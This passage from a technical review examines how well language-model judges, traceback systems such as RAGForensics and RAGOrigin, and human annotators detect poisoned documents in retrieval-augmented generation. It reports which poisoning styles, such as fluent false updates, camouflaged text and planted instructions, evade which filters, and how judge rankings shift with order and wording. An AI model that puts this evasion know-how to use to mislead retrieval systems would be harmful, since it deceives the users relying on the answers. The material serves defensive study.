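| PIA: a command that includes the question | 1 | 63.7% | 31.4% | 5.4% |
| CorruptRAG: the question and a false "update" | 1 | 85.5% | 71.0% | 5.5% |
| CamoDocs: partly garbled, partly fluent | 10 | 75.9% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| CamoDocs with the question added | 10 | – | 72.6% | 7.8% |

These percentages measure the share of attacks that succeeded after filtering, which can differ from the share of poisoned documents the filter missed. The link is fairly direct for the two attack types with one planted document. The language model filter seems to have stopped about half of the commands that would otherwise have worked, but only about one in six of the false updates. These estimates are approximate because the filter also removes clean documents it classifies as irrelevant, which may leave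 the planted document with less competition.

With ten planted documents per question, the fall from 75.9% to 71.2% is a much weaker guide to the filter's recall. In a related *CamoDocs* experiment, about 94% of the five documents retrieved for each HotpotQA question were planted. If all five are planted and any one of them is enough to mislead the answering model, the filter must remove all five to prevent the attack. A filter that catches each one independently with 57% probability would do this for about 6% of questions (0.57⁵), but so would a filter with 6% recall that accepts or rejects all five together. The observed fall is about 6% of the original figure, so the filter's recall on these documents could be anywhere from very poor to better than half.

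The answering model also affects the result. With the same filter in place, CorruptRAG succeeded on 75% of questions when GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and on 55% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. GPT-5.4 mini dates from 2026, but these experiments used it only to answer questions, not to judge documents.

On HotpotQA, the retriever already selected the planted documents nearly every time, so adding the user's question to them as an extra line could do little to improve retrieval. The addition reduced the attack's success under the question check from 75% to 8%. Under the language model filter, success barely changed, at 71% without the question and 73% with it. The filter was given the user's question and could have compared it with the documents, but apparently it did not treat a match as suspicious. One possible explanation is that it was also told to consider relevance, and a document that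 repeats the question looks highly relevant.

A smaller model did much better with a more specific instruction, so the instruction evidently mattered more here than the size of the model. *CamoDocs* also used Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, to detect documents that contained the question or a close paraphrase of it. On planted documents with a reworded question, this detector held attack success to between 6% and 8%, compared with 33% to 73% for the general filter on the same documents.

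The specific check cannot detect a planted document that does not repeat the question, and 73% of attacks with the unmodified CamoDocs documents still succeeded against the Qwen3-4B detector. Many of those documents look strange to a person. In one example, a passage about a rock album mentions Skype, Snapchat and PowerShell before it turns into a fluent false statement. The general filter's instructions didn't mention garbled text, which GPT-4o mini recognised better than any other sign when its prompt mentioned it.

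When no documents were planted, the text comparison changed the accuracy of three answering models by less than one percentage point on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. On MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.3 points.

### When the judge also knows the wrong answer

An investigator who starts from a reported wrong answer can show that answer to the judge. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does this with a system called RAGForensics, which retrieves the most relevant texts, removes those the judge flags, and repeats the search until it finds no more poisoned texts among the top results.

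*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested RAGForensics on a RAG system that used GPT-4o mini to write answers, with five attacks that plant a false answer and four that make the system refuse to answer. The paper also tested SELF-RAG, which uses a specially trained language model to decide whether a text supports an answer, and its own system, RAGOrigin. The table gives the ranges on Natural Questions.

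| System | Miss rate, false answers | False-positive rate, false answers | Miss rate, refusals | False-positive rate, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 0–1% | 4–5% | 61–80% | 0–2% |
| SELF-RAG | 0–2% | 72–94% | 0–49% | 0–46% |
| RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% | 0% | 0–1% |

Models recognise fluent poisoned text far more often when they know the wrong answer it supports. RAGForensics missed none of the documents from the version of PoisonedRAG that opens with a question, one of the five false-answer attacks. GPT-4o mini, given only the text, missed 98.9% of that type on BioASQ. The collections and procedures differ, but a gap this large is unsurprising because RAGForensics had the false statement in its instructions, while GPT-4o mini had to guess what was false.

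SELF-RAG flagged nearly all the planted texts but also most of the clean ones, which shows that the wrong answer alone isn't enough to identify a poisoned document. A page on the same subject can seem to support an answer without having caused it.

RAGForensics often missed texts planted to make the model refuse to answer. Its miss rate was 54% to 87% on HotpotQA, and 65% to 79% on Natural Questions when GPT-4o wrote the answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a language model to judge whether a text and an answer belong together. The planted texts contain instructions, which misled the judge as well as the answering model. Any language model used as a judge faces this risk, because it has to read a document to assess it.

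RAGOrigin avoids asking for an opinion. It sorts the collection by similarity to the question and gives the answering model five texts at a time. It keeps adding groups until at least half of them fail to reproduce the wrong answer. Each text in those groups then gets three scores:

- how similar it is to the question in the retriever's numerical representation
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text
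- how well the same model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question

The last score is an average of log probabilities. Suppose the wrong answer is a phone number and each digit counts as one token. Given the fraudulent page, the model might assign each digit a probability of 0.95, for an average log probability of −0.05. Given a page with no phone number, the probability would be 0.1, the chance of guessing a digit at random, and the average would be −2.30. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, divides the texts into two groups, and labels the group with the higher average as poisoned.

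This measures influence more than suspicion, and it needs very little judgement from the model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about one sixteenth as many parameters, accuracy on Natural Questions was still between 97% and 100%. The comparison comes from RAGOrigin's own developers, several of whom had also worked on RAGForensics. The method always divides the texts into two groups and flags some of them as responsible, so someone must first establish that poisoning caused the error.

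### False claims that leave no sign

A poisoned copy of the cruise line's help page might change only the phone number and keep the same grammar, layout and tone. A judge that sees both pages but doesn't know the real number would have no basis for choosing between them, so its AUROC over many such pairs would be 0.5. Being better at judging style wouldn't help, because both pages have the same style.

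A model that already knows the right answer can notice when a document contradicts it. GPT-4o mini and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are weaker than current models, and a stronger judge would probably catch more false claims about well-known facts and might also recognise more commands. But RAG systems exist largely to supply facts that the model doesn't know. *CamoDocs* found that Llama 3.1 8B, given no documents, correctly answered 37% of questions in HotpotQA and 3% in NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events.

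A model that relies on its memory can also mistake true documents for poisoned ones. TrustRAG, a defence that removes tight clusters of similar documents and documents that conflict with the model's own knowledge, discarded 91% of the retrieved documents on NeoQA when none of them were poisoned. Answer accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Clustering may have caused much of that loss, but a judge that relies on memory still risks rejecting internal company files and true documents about recent events.

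A model might also recognise a poisoned document by comparing it with the other candidates. If nine pages give one number and the tenth gives another, the tenth deserves attention. This works only if the other pages mention the number and most of them are right. On HotpotQA, where nearly all the retrieved documents were planted, the odd one out would usually have been genuine.

Even when a model notices a conflict between sources, it may favour the false one. In one of Chen and colleagues' demonstrations, GPT-5 in its thinking mode answered a question about a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters had reported five injured passengers, while the planted page claimed that the crash had injured two pedestrians and nobody on board. GPT-5 mentioned the disagreement but preferred the planted page, on the grounds that it cited official bulletins, which did not exist. The team had added the page to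 the search results by hand and asked GPT-5 to answer the question without warning it about poisoning. A judge with such a warning might have been more careful, but it would still have needed to look up the bulletins to discover that they were invented.

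## How stable is a model's ranking?

A ranking is stable if the judge gives the same order when it ranks the same documents again, and correct if the poisoned documents come first. Stability is easier to test because the tester doesn't need to know which documents are poisoned, but a stable judge can still be useless. Suppose a judge always ranks ten hotline pages by length, longest first, and the fraudulent page is the shortest. The fraudulent page comes last every time the operator shuffles the pages and asks again, so the AUROC is 0.

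A language model can judge consistently and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models that chose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs (0.992 on a scale with a maximum of 1). But it strongly favoured answers in one of the two positions, and on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with known right answers, its agreement with the correct labels was only 0.289 after a correction for chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar pattern in essay marking, where judges gave consistent scores that were wrong in a direction particular to each judge, so repeating the marking made the scores more precise without correcting them.

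Nobody seems to have published a test of how stable a suspicion ranking is. The studies below had models rank or judge by relevance, quality, factual accuracy or need, and the effects they found could be larger or smaller for suspicion.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It takes every pair of documents and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Without ties, the formula is

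τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

Suppose a judge ranks five pages as A, B, C, D, E and then, on a second run, as B, C, A, D, E. Of the ten pairs of pages, two have changed order (A and B, A and C) and eight have not. Kendall's τ is therefore (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The share of pairs that changed order is always (1 − τ)/2, here 20%.

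If the second run had been A, B, D, E, C, tau would also be 0.6, because only C's order relative to D and E changes. An operator who removes the top page would still remove A in this case, but would remove a different page in the earlier one. A stability test should therefore report both tau and how often the top page changes.

### The order of the candidates

Researchers measure order effects by shuffling the same items several times, having the model rank each version, and averaging tau over all pairs of rankings (*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, 2025). Bito, Ren and He did this with three small models that ranked 25 films or books for a user (*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, 2026). They read each ranking directly from the model's probabilities, so only the shuffling could change it. Average tau was between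 0.58 and 0.70, which means that 15% to 21% of pairs of items changed order between two shuffles. A suspicion judge with the same sensitivity would reverse about 7 to 9 of the 45 pairs in a set of ten documents.

Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, propose two causes of positional bias. One is the architecture of language models, in which attention tends to weaken with distance while the first tokens attract a large share of it regardless of content. The other is training data, because models learn to rank from search results in which the relevant passages already tend to be near the top. In their tests, passages near the end of the input were less likely to move up. They also note that when a model leaves a document out of its answer, the software usually adds it at the bottom. A suspicion ranking could therefore list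 an omitted poisoned page among the least suspicious.

The direction of the position effect varies. In Bito and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 3B favoured items late in the input. An operator therefore can't correct for the effect with a general rule and has to measure it for the judge in use.

The order in which a judge sees two answers matters more when the choice is hard. When Norman and colleagues swapped the answers, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of items in MT-Bench, a set of general requests, and on 17% in JudgeBench, a harder set. GPT-4o mini, the model in Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no test, changed its verdict on 13% and 38%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest judges, were steadier on JudgeBench. Fluent false passages are hard for a suspicion judge to assess, so order may have the largest effect where the ranking is most needed.

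Correcting a judge's average preference for certain positions doesn't necessarily make its rankings stable. One correction that Bito and colleagues tried gave every input position a fairly even chance of reaching the top five, and it put a suitable item there more often than any other method. Yet its rankings were the least stable, with tau between them below 0.13.

### Repeated runs

A model can rank the same documents differently on a second run, partly because of the randomness that the temperature setting controls. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable word, but cloud services still give varying results. One likely reason is that tiny rounding differences, which depend on what other requests the hardware is processing, can change the choice when two words are almost equally probable.

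In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four language models judge answer quality, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. Two runs of the steadiest judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts, compared with up to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs disagreed on about 5%, concentrated in a minority of close cases. On one benchmark, seven eighths of its verdicts never changed in ten runs, while two runs disagreed about 40% of the time on the rest.

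The evidence on temperature is mixed. Earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that inconsistency in two Qwen models barely changed between temperatures 0.1 and 0.9. For the smaller model, it stayed near 0.13 on easy items and 0.38 on hard ones. A low temperature requires no extra computation and may help, but it won't make verdicts reliable in cases that are ambiguous to the judge.

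Averages are much steadier than single verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on hundreds of prompts produced the same top five models in all ten runs. Similarly, a Stealthiness Rank averaged over 1,000 lists could stay almost the same in a rerun even if many of the individual rankings changed, and an operator has to act on the individual rankings.

*Street-Level AI* (2025) had small models rank households through pairwise comparisons and found that repeated rankings by the same model correlated only weakly.

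### The wording of the instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings of the same instruction. They also repeated each wording to subtract the judge's ordinary run-to-run noise. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, roughly three times as much as on the next most affected task. Judges were more consistent when choosing between two passages or two answers. This modestly favours comparing documents over scoring them, although the tasks also differed in subject. In a much smaller test of ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording could change the verdict a judge gave most often over 20 trials.

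The role assigned in a prompt can also matter. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) varied a few words in the role given to Llama 3.1 8B. When the role described a bad ranker, the quality of the model's search rankings ranged from 0.09 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Roles that described a good ranker gave steadier results, which is mildly reassuring for prompts like Chen and colleagues', where the judge is a security expert.

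Judges can also respond too little to a change in meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for judging answers to health questions, so a judge following them should have reversed every verdict. Only 17% of verdicts reversed for answers from Gemma and 32% for answers from LLaMA. A suspicion judge might likewise rank documents by general quality, whatever the prompt asks. One check is to ask for the most trustworthy document first and see whether the order reverses. Another is to ask for a ranking by writing quality. A judge that returns the same order for suspicion and writing quality adds little beyond a measure of fluency.

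A candidate can also contain text written to influence the judge, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) lists susceptibility to manipulation among the known failings of language model judges.

### The choice of judge

Different judges often agree on the extremes and disagree in the middle. Ayyagari's four judges ranked ten AI models by the quality of their answers, and tau between two judges' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.96. A tau of 0.42 means that the two judges ordered 13 of the 45 pairs of models differently, though answers cut off at a length limit may have added to the disagreement. On the same benchmark, tau between the rankings by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, was 0.78, or about five reversed pairs. An operator who upgrades the judge should therefore expect some rankings to change and should test the new judge.

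GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini agreed closely on Chen and colleagues' seven types of poisoned document, but mostly because of easy contrasts, such as scrambled tokens versus polished prose. Ten ordinary pages on one subject would be harder to tell apart, so agreement would probably be lower.

A model's ranking on one task doesn't reliably predict its ranking on another. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench. Neither benchmark involves poisoned documents.

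Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own responses, and examines writing style and training data as possible factors. Earlier work described in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that are better at recognising their own text also favour it more. A judge with this preference might rank an honest page in clumsy English as more suspicious than a false page written by a related model.

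Self-preference is hard to distinguish from good judgement. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* points out, a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. In Ayyagari's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3-235B on one benchmark, while three Claude judges disagreed. Self-preference could explain this result, but so could the cut-off answers.

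The Stealthiness Rank allows a rough check for self-preference. OpenAI made both the judge and the model that wrote the MIRAGE documents, while a Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the PARADOX documents. Neither type was consistently ahead when each document targeted one claim, but MIRAGE led by more than half a place in every collection when each document changed several. That lead could reflect self-preference, or the smaller Meta model may have struggled with the longer rewriting task. To separate these explanations, researchers could have models from several companies write the same false page, then have models from the same companies judge every version.

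### Longer lists

A longer list gives the judge many more close decisions, since ten documents form 45 pairs and 50 form 1,225. It also lengthens the prompt and may force the system to rank in groups. The usual procedure starts at the end of the list, ranks that group, and carries its top half into the next. Qiao and colleagues' rankers handled 20 passages at a time and moved ten places between groups.

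With 50 documents, this takes four requests. A poisoned page that starts in place 50 has to rank in the top half of each of three groups to reach the last one. If the judge ranks it there 90% of the time in each group, and the results are independent, the page reaches the last group in about 73% of cases (0.9³). A page that starts fifth is already in the last group. The starting order can therefore affect the result even if the judge has no preference for any position.

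Shorter lists avoid this problem but don't remove order effects. Bito and colleagues tested one model with 15, 25 and 50 items, and the same methods were the most consistent at all three lengths.

### Circular comparisons

A judge that compares two pages at a time can give verdicts that no single ranking satisfies. For example, it might rate page A more suspicious than B because of its tone, B more suspicious than C because of its layout, and C more suspicious than A because of its phone number.

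*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found circular judgements of answer quality, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in 4% to 8% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo, they were most common when the three answers came from models of similar ability. Random choices would give 25%, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are circular. Both judges are old, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer contradictions in a stronger judge than in a weaker one. Better prompts may not help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six templates with limited success.

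Scoring each document separately can't produce a circle, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, because numbers always have an order. A listwise ranking can't contain one either, but an inconsistent judge may rank the same documents differently when they are presented in a different order. In Bito and colleagues' tests, even the ranking that best fitted the results of all 20 shuffles contradicted 10% to 14% of the pairwise preferences in those results.

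Pairwise methods need a rule for combining contradictory verdicts. The simplest is to count how many comparisons each document wins. The Bradley–Terry model instead gives each document a strength β and assumes that

P(i is judged more suspicious than j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

A document whose strength is 1 higher than another's beats it about 73% of the time. Fitting finds the strengths that best explain all the verdicts together, so if three documents beat each other in a circle, their strengths move closer together and the circle doesn't block the ranking. When Xu and colleagues compared every pair and fitted this model, their ranking's Kendall correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes rose from 82.1% to 86.3%.

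The drawback of comparing every pair is the number of requests. Ten documents need 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, as in a method described by *Instruction Distillation Makes Large Language Models Efficient Zero-shot Rankers* (2023). *SPD* (2026) lists methods that need fewer requests because they sort documents by comparing only some pairs, or by choosing the best of a small group. Sorting assumes that the verdicts are consistent. If they are circular, the final order depends on which comparisons the system happened to make.

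Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, suggest counting the circles before relying on a pairwise ranking. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − (circular triples / largest possible number of circular triples).

Ten documents form 120 triples, of which at most 40 can be circular. A judge with six circular triples scores 0.85, while one that guesses would average 30 and score 0.25. A judge that ranks pages by length would score 1, so a high score is no evidence that the ranking is correct.

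### Averaging over shuffles

Averaging reduces order effects without changing the judge. The procedure is:

1. Give every document a permanent identifier that the judge doesn't see.
2. Shuffle the documents and name them Doc1, Doc2 and so on.
3. Ask the judge for a ranking.
4. Match the names to the identifiers and record each document's place.
5. Repeat with new shuffles until there are K rankings.
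6. Average each document's places and sort from the lowest average to the highest.

Suppose the fraudulent hotline page ranks 1st, 2nd and 6th for suspicion in three shuffles, and an honest page ranks 3rd, 3rd and 2nd. Their average ranks are 3.0 and 2.67, so the honest page is rated more suspicious overall, although it ranked below the fraudulent page in two of the three shuffles. Their median ranks are 2 and 3, which puts the fraudulent page ahead. With only a few shuffles, both the average and the median are worth checking.

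The table shows the number of requests needed to rank ten documents and the agreement that Bito and colleagues measured on lists of 25 films or books.

| Method | Requests for ten documents | Tau between repeated results |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Average of three shuffles | 3 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Pick the top item, remove it, reshuffle the rest | 10 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Every pair in both orders | 90 | Not tested |

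Three shuffles can run at the same time, so they add cost but little delay. Picking one item at a time is slower because each request depends on the one before.

Averaging can also make a judge more accurate. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, asked judges to find the most factually reliable of four answers. This task is closer to detecting false passages than ranking films is, though none of the answers was a poisoned document. They showed each judge the answers in seven orders and combined the resulting scores and ranks. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 91.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. These gains took 21 requests per question instead of one, because the results were pooled over three rounds of seven orders. In a single round, three orders gave GPT-5.4 most of its gain. Repeating the same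 order several times didn't reliably help, which suggests the shuffling mattered more than the extra requests.

The remaining errors show the limit of this approach. If a judge had an independent 86% chance of being right in each order, a majority of seven would be right 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues reached 91%, so GPT-5.4 must have made many of the same mistakes whatever the order. In general, if each ranking has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two rankings have correlation r, the variance of an average of K rankings is

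σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Averaging seven shuffles reduces the typical error by 62% if errors are uncorrelated between shuffles (r = 0), but by only 24% if r = 0.5. If a judge lacks the cruise line's real number, its error is much the same in every shuffle, so averaging won't remove it.

### Which gaps in the Stealthiness Rank mean something?

The Stealthiness Rank is already an average, so its sampling error can be estimated. If a type's places are spread evenly from 1 to 7, their variance is (7² − 1)/12 = 4 and their standard deviation is 2. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per collection. With one list per trial, the standard error of an average place is

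2 / √1,000 ≈ 0.063.

The true figure is probably smaller for most types, because their documents stay in one part of the list. Garbled documents, for example, nearly always rank in the top three.

Comparing two types requires the standard error of the gap between them. Two documents in one list can't share a place, so when one moves up another has to move down, and the gap varies more than it would if the places were independent. If all seven places were random, the standard error of a gap would be about 0.097, and a gap would need to exceed 0.19 to be significant at the 95% level. If the four readable types only exchanged places 4 to 7 at random, the threshold would be 0.11. Without the individual rankings, it is uncertain whether gaps between 0.11 and 0.19 are significant.

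The table applies these thresholds to the version in which each document targets one claim. A positive number means the type named first looked less suspicious.

| Gap | BioASQ | FinQA | TiEBe | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection over CorpusPoisoning | 2.36 | 1.65 | 1.87 | Yes |
| Lowest-ranked fluent type over Prompt Injection | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.34 | Yes |
| MIRAGE over PoisonedRAG-B | −0.15 | 0.66 | 0.23 | Yes on FinQA and TiEBe, uncertain on BioASQ |
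| MIRAGE over PARADOX | −0.03 | 0.18 | −0.13 | No on BioASQ, uncertain elsewhere |

The separation between garbled text, commands and fluent text is therefore far too large to be due to chance. No type of fluent text is clearly the least suspicious in all three collections. In the version with several changed claims, MIRAGE clearly leads PoisonedRAG-B on FinQA, by 0.48, but its lead of 0.16 on BioASQ is uncertain.

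This calculation already includes run-to-run noise and random shuffling, because both contribute to the spread of places across the lists. It doesn't include the effects of the judge and the prompt, which were the same in every trial. If another wording of the six signs would move a type by 0.3 of a place, you wouldn't detect it even with a million lists that used the original wording. The same budget would be better spent repeating a few hundred lists with a reworded prompt and a judge from another company.

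## How do human reviewers compare?

Human reviewers, like language models, flag most garbled documents but few fluent false ones. The evidence comes from a few small studies in which people rated, searched or compared documents. None had them rank a whole candidate set by suspicion.

### Ten annotators and 600 documents

*SilentRetrieval*, which introduces a poisoning method that produces fluent documents, reports the largest study. Ten annotators with experience in language-processing research rated 150 documents from that method, 150 from PoisonedRAG, 150 clean ones, and 150 from the method Chen and colleagues call CorpusPoisoning, which produces garbled text. They scored each document from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility (whether it reads like fact, not whether it is true) and suspicion. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspicion rating was at least 4.

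| Documents | Fluency | Coherence | Plausibility | Suspicion | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.52 | 4.41 | 4.38 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| New method (fluent) | 4.03 | 3.84 | 3.71 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| CorpusPoisoning (garbled) | 1.87 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The flag rate for clean documents is the annotators' false-positive rate, and the other three rates are their recall. The PoisonedRAG documents in this study were visibly clumsy, so they probably differed from the PoisonedRAG-B passages that GPT-4o mini almost never flagged.

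These annotators were only twice as likely to flag a fluent poisoned document as a clean one. Suppose they reviewed a thousand candidate sets, each with nine genuine hotline pages and one fluent fraudulent page. At the same rates, they would flag about 147 fraudulent pages and 660 genuine ones, so only 18% of their flags would be right. If the fraudulent pages were garbled, 56% of their flags would be right.

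Flags alone also give a rough AUROC. If a tie between two documents counts as half, the formula is

AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2.

The result is 0.54 for the fluent documents, barely better than guessing, and 0.88 for the garbled ones. The full ratings contain more information than the flags, so they could give a higher figure.

### What a p-value of 0.064 means

The annotators flagged 22 of the 150 fluent poisoned documents and 11 of the 150 clean ones. Fisher's exact test, which compares two such proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.064. If the two kinds of document had the same true flag rate, about 6.4% of studies this size would find a gap at least this large. The gap is therefore not statistically significant at the conventional 5% threshold.

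The two rates could still differ, even though the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 15 percentage points, so people might flag the fluent documents no more often than clean text, or about three times as often. Significance also depends on the choice of test, since an ordinary chi-squared test on the same counts gives a p-value of 0.042.

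The study was also too small to settle the matter. If the true rates were exactly 7.3% and 14.7%, a study with 150 documents of each kind would find a significant difference a little less than half the time. With about 300 of each, it would find one 80% of the time.

To show that people can't tell poisoned documents from clean ones, researchers would first have to choose a difference small enough to ignore, such as 5 percentage points. The whole interval would then have to lie within that margin, but here it extends to 15 points. *SilentRetrieval* doesn't claim that the two are indistinguishable and describes its documents as somewhat more suspicious than clean text.

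The fluent poisoned documents also had worse average ratings than the clean ones on all four scales. The gap was widest for plausibility (0.67 points, compared with 0.49 for fluency), so some annotators may have doubted the content even when the prose was good. A significance test on the suspicion ratings might have detected a difference that the flags did not show, because flagging treats a rating of 3.9 the same as a rating of 1.

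### Agreement between annotators

The annotators' agreement was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance agreement. The alpha of 0.74 covers all 600 documents, half of which came from the two methods with visibly faulty text. Easy documents like these can produce a high alpha on their own.

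Suppose two reviewers read 200 documents. Both flag all 100 garbled ones, and each flags 10 of the 100 fluent ones at random. They disagree on about 18 documents, or 9%. Since each flags 55% of the documents overall, they would disagree on 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% by chance. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.09/0.495, or 0.82, even though the reviewers agree on the fluent documents no more than chance would predict. A separate alpha for the clean and fluent documents would show whether the annotators found the same passages suspicious.

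The flags also came from averaged ratings. If one annotator rates a passage 5 and the others rate it 2, the average is below 4 and the passage isn't flagged. An operator with a single reviewer could therefore see quite different recall and false-positive rates.

### Reviewers with Wikipedia experience

In a smaller study in *SilentRetrieval*, three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia read 150 poisoned passages formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs, 50 from each method. They judged whether each one would survive new page patrol, in which experienced editors check new articles. They expected 78% of the fluent passages to survive, compared with 34% of the PoisonedRAG passages and 12% of the garbled ones. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance.

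The passages ranked in the same order as in the larger study, but the 78% is hard to interpret because the volunteers saw no clean passages. Patrollers also reject honest pages, for example when they cite no sources, so the volunteers might have rejected clean passages just as often. With 50 passages, sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way. The volunteers also lacked the account history and surrounding page that real patrollers can check.

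### Searching medical texts

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral candidates in medicine looked for poisoned texts in a larger pool of 200 medical texts, of which 2, 5, 10 or 20 were poisoned. The poisoned texts kept the style of clinical reports but changed details such as the severity of a finding or the recommended follow-up.

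The team reports the result as F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The same formula in counts is

F1 = 2 × poisoned texts caught / (texts flagged + poisoned texts in the pool).

A perfect search scores 1, and a search that catches nothing scores 0. The candidates averaged 0.49 when 20 of the texts were poisoned, but 0.09 when 2 were. Yang and colleagues conclude that even experts struggle to find poisoned texts, especially when they are rare.

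F1 would fall in this way even if the readers' skill stayed the same. Take a reader who always catches 81% of poisoned texts and wrongly flags 17% of clean ones. With 20 poisoned texts in the pool, this reader catches about 16 and wrongly flags about 31, for a precision of 35%. With 2 poisoned texts, the reader catches about 1.6 and wrongly flags about 34, for a precision of under 5%. Recall hasn't changed, but the false alarms now swamp the few correct flags. For a reader with recall r and false-positive rate f, and a pool with base rate b, the expected counts give

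F1 = 2rb / (rb + f(1 − b) + b).

The table compares the published results with those of two such imaginary readers and with those of someone who flags every text, the best strategy for a reader who is only guessing.

| Poisoned texts in 200 | Published F1 | Recall 81%, false positives 17% | Recall 50%, false positives 6% | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
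| 5 (2.5%) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 10 (5%) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 20 (10%) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Both hypothetical readers come close to the published figures, although one catches far more poisoned texts than the other. The base rate can therefore explain most of the fall, and the F1 scores can't show how many poisoned texts the candidates found. The ambiguity is worst in the smallest search, where a reader who flags 21 texts and catches one of the two poisoned ones gets the same F1 score (2/23, or 0.087) as a reader who flags 44 and catches both (4/46).

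The candidates did about three to five times as well as someone who flagged everything, so they evidently noticed something. Perhaps their training helped them spot a finding that didn't fit the rest of a report. The evidence is weak because there were only two readers and as few as two poisoned texts, but it gives little support to the idea that experts are helpless. Recall and false-positive rates would have made the result much clearer, since neither changes automatically with the base rate.

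### Choosing between two versions

The human experiment closest to a blind comparison is about academic peer review. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied small changes to research papers that lead language models to review the papers more favorably. They recruited 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field. In the first task, students saw a clean paper beside an altered one and had to pick the altered paper or say they couldn't tell. In the second, they saw one altered paper, were told what type of change it contained, and had to find the altered paragraph.

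The published accuracy seems to include only students who gave an answer, because for most types of change, the accuracy and the share of students who couldn't tell add up to more than 100%. The fourth column below shows the estimated accuracy if the undecided students had guessed.

| Change to the paper | Couldn't tell which paper | Correct, of those who chose | Correct if the rest had guessed | Found the paragraph, of those who answered |
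|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 55% | 62% | 55% | 96% |
| Stray punctuation inside words | 41% | 88% | 72% | 69% |
| Odd synonyms | 45% | 63% | 57% | 26% |
| Substitutes that fit the context | 72% | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| Sentences in a biblical style | 24% | 73% | 67% | 21% |

Accuracy in a forced choice between one clean and one altered document is equivalent to AUROC, so the fourth column can be read as AUROC values, ranging from 0.50 (guessing) to 0.72. These figures are rough. If each student judged one pair per type, only about nine students chose a paper in the fourth row.

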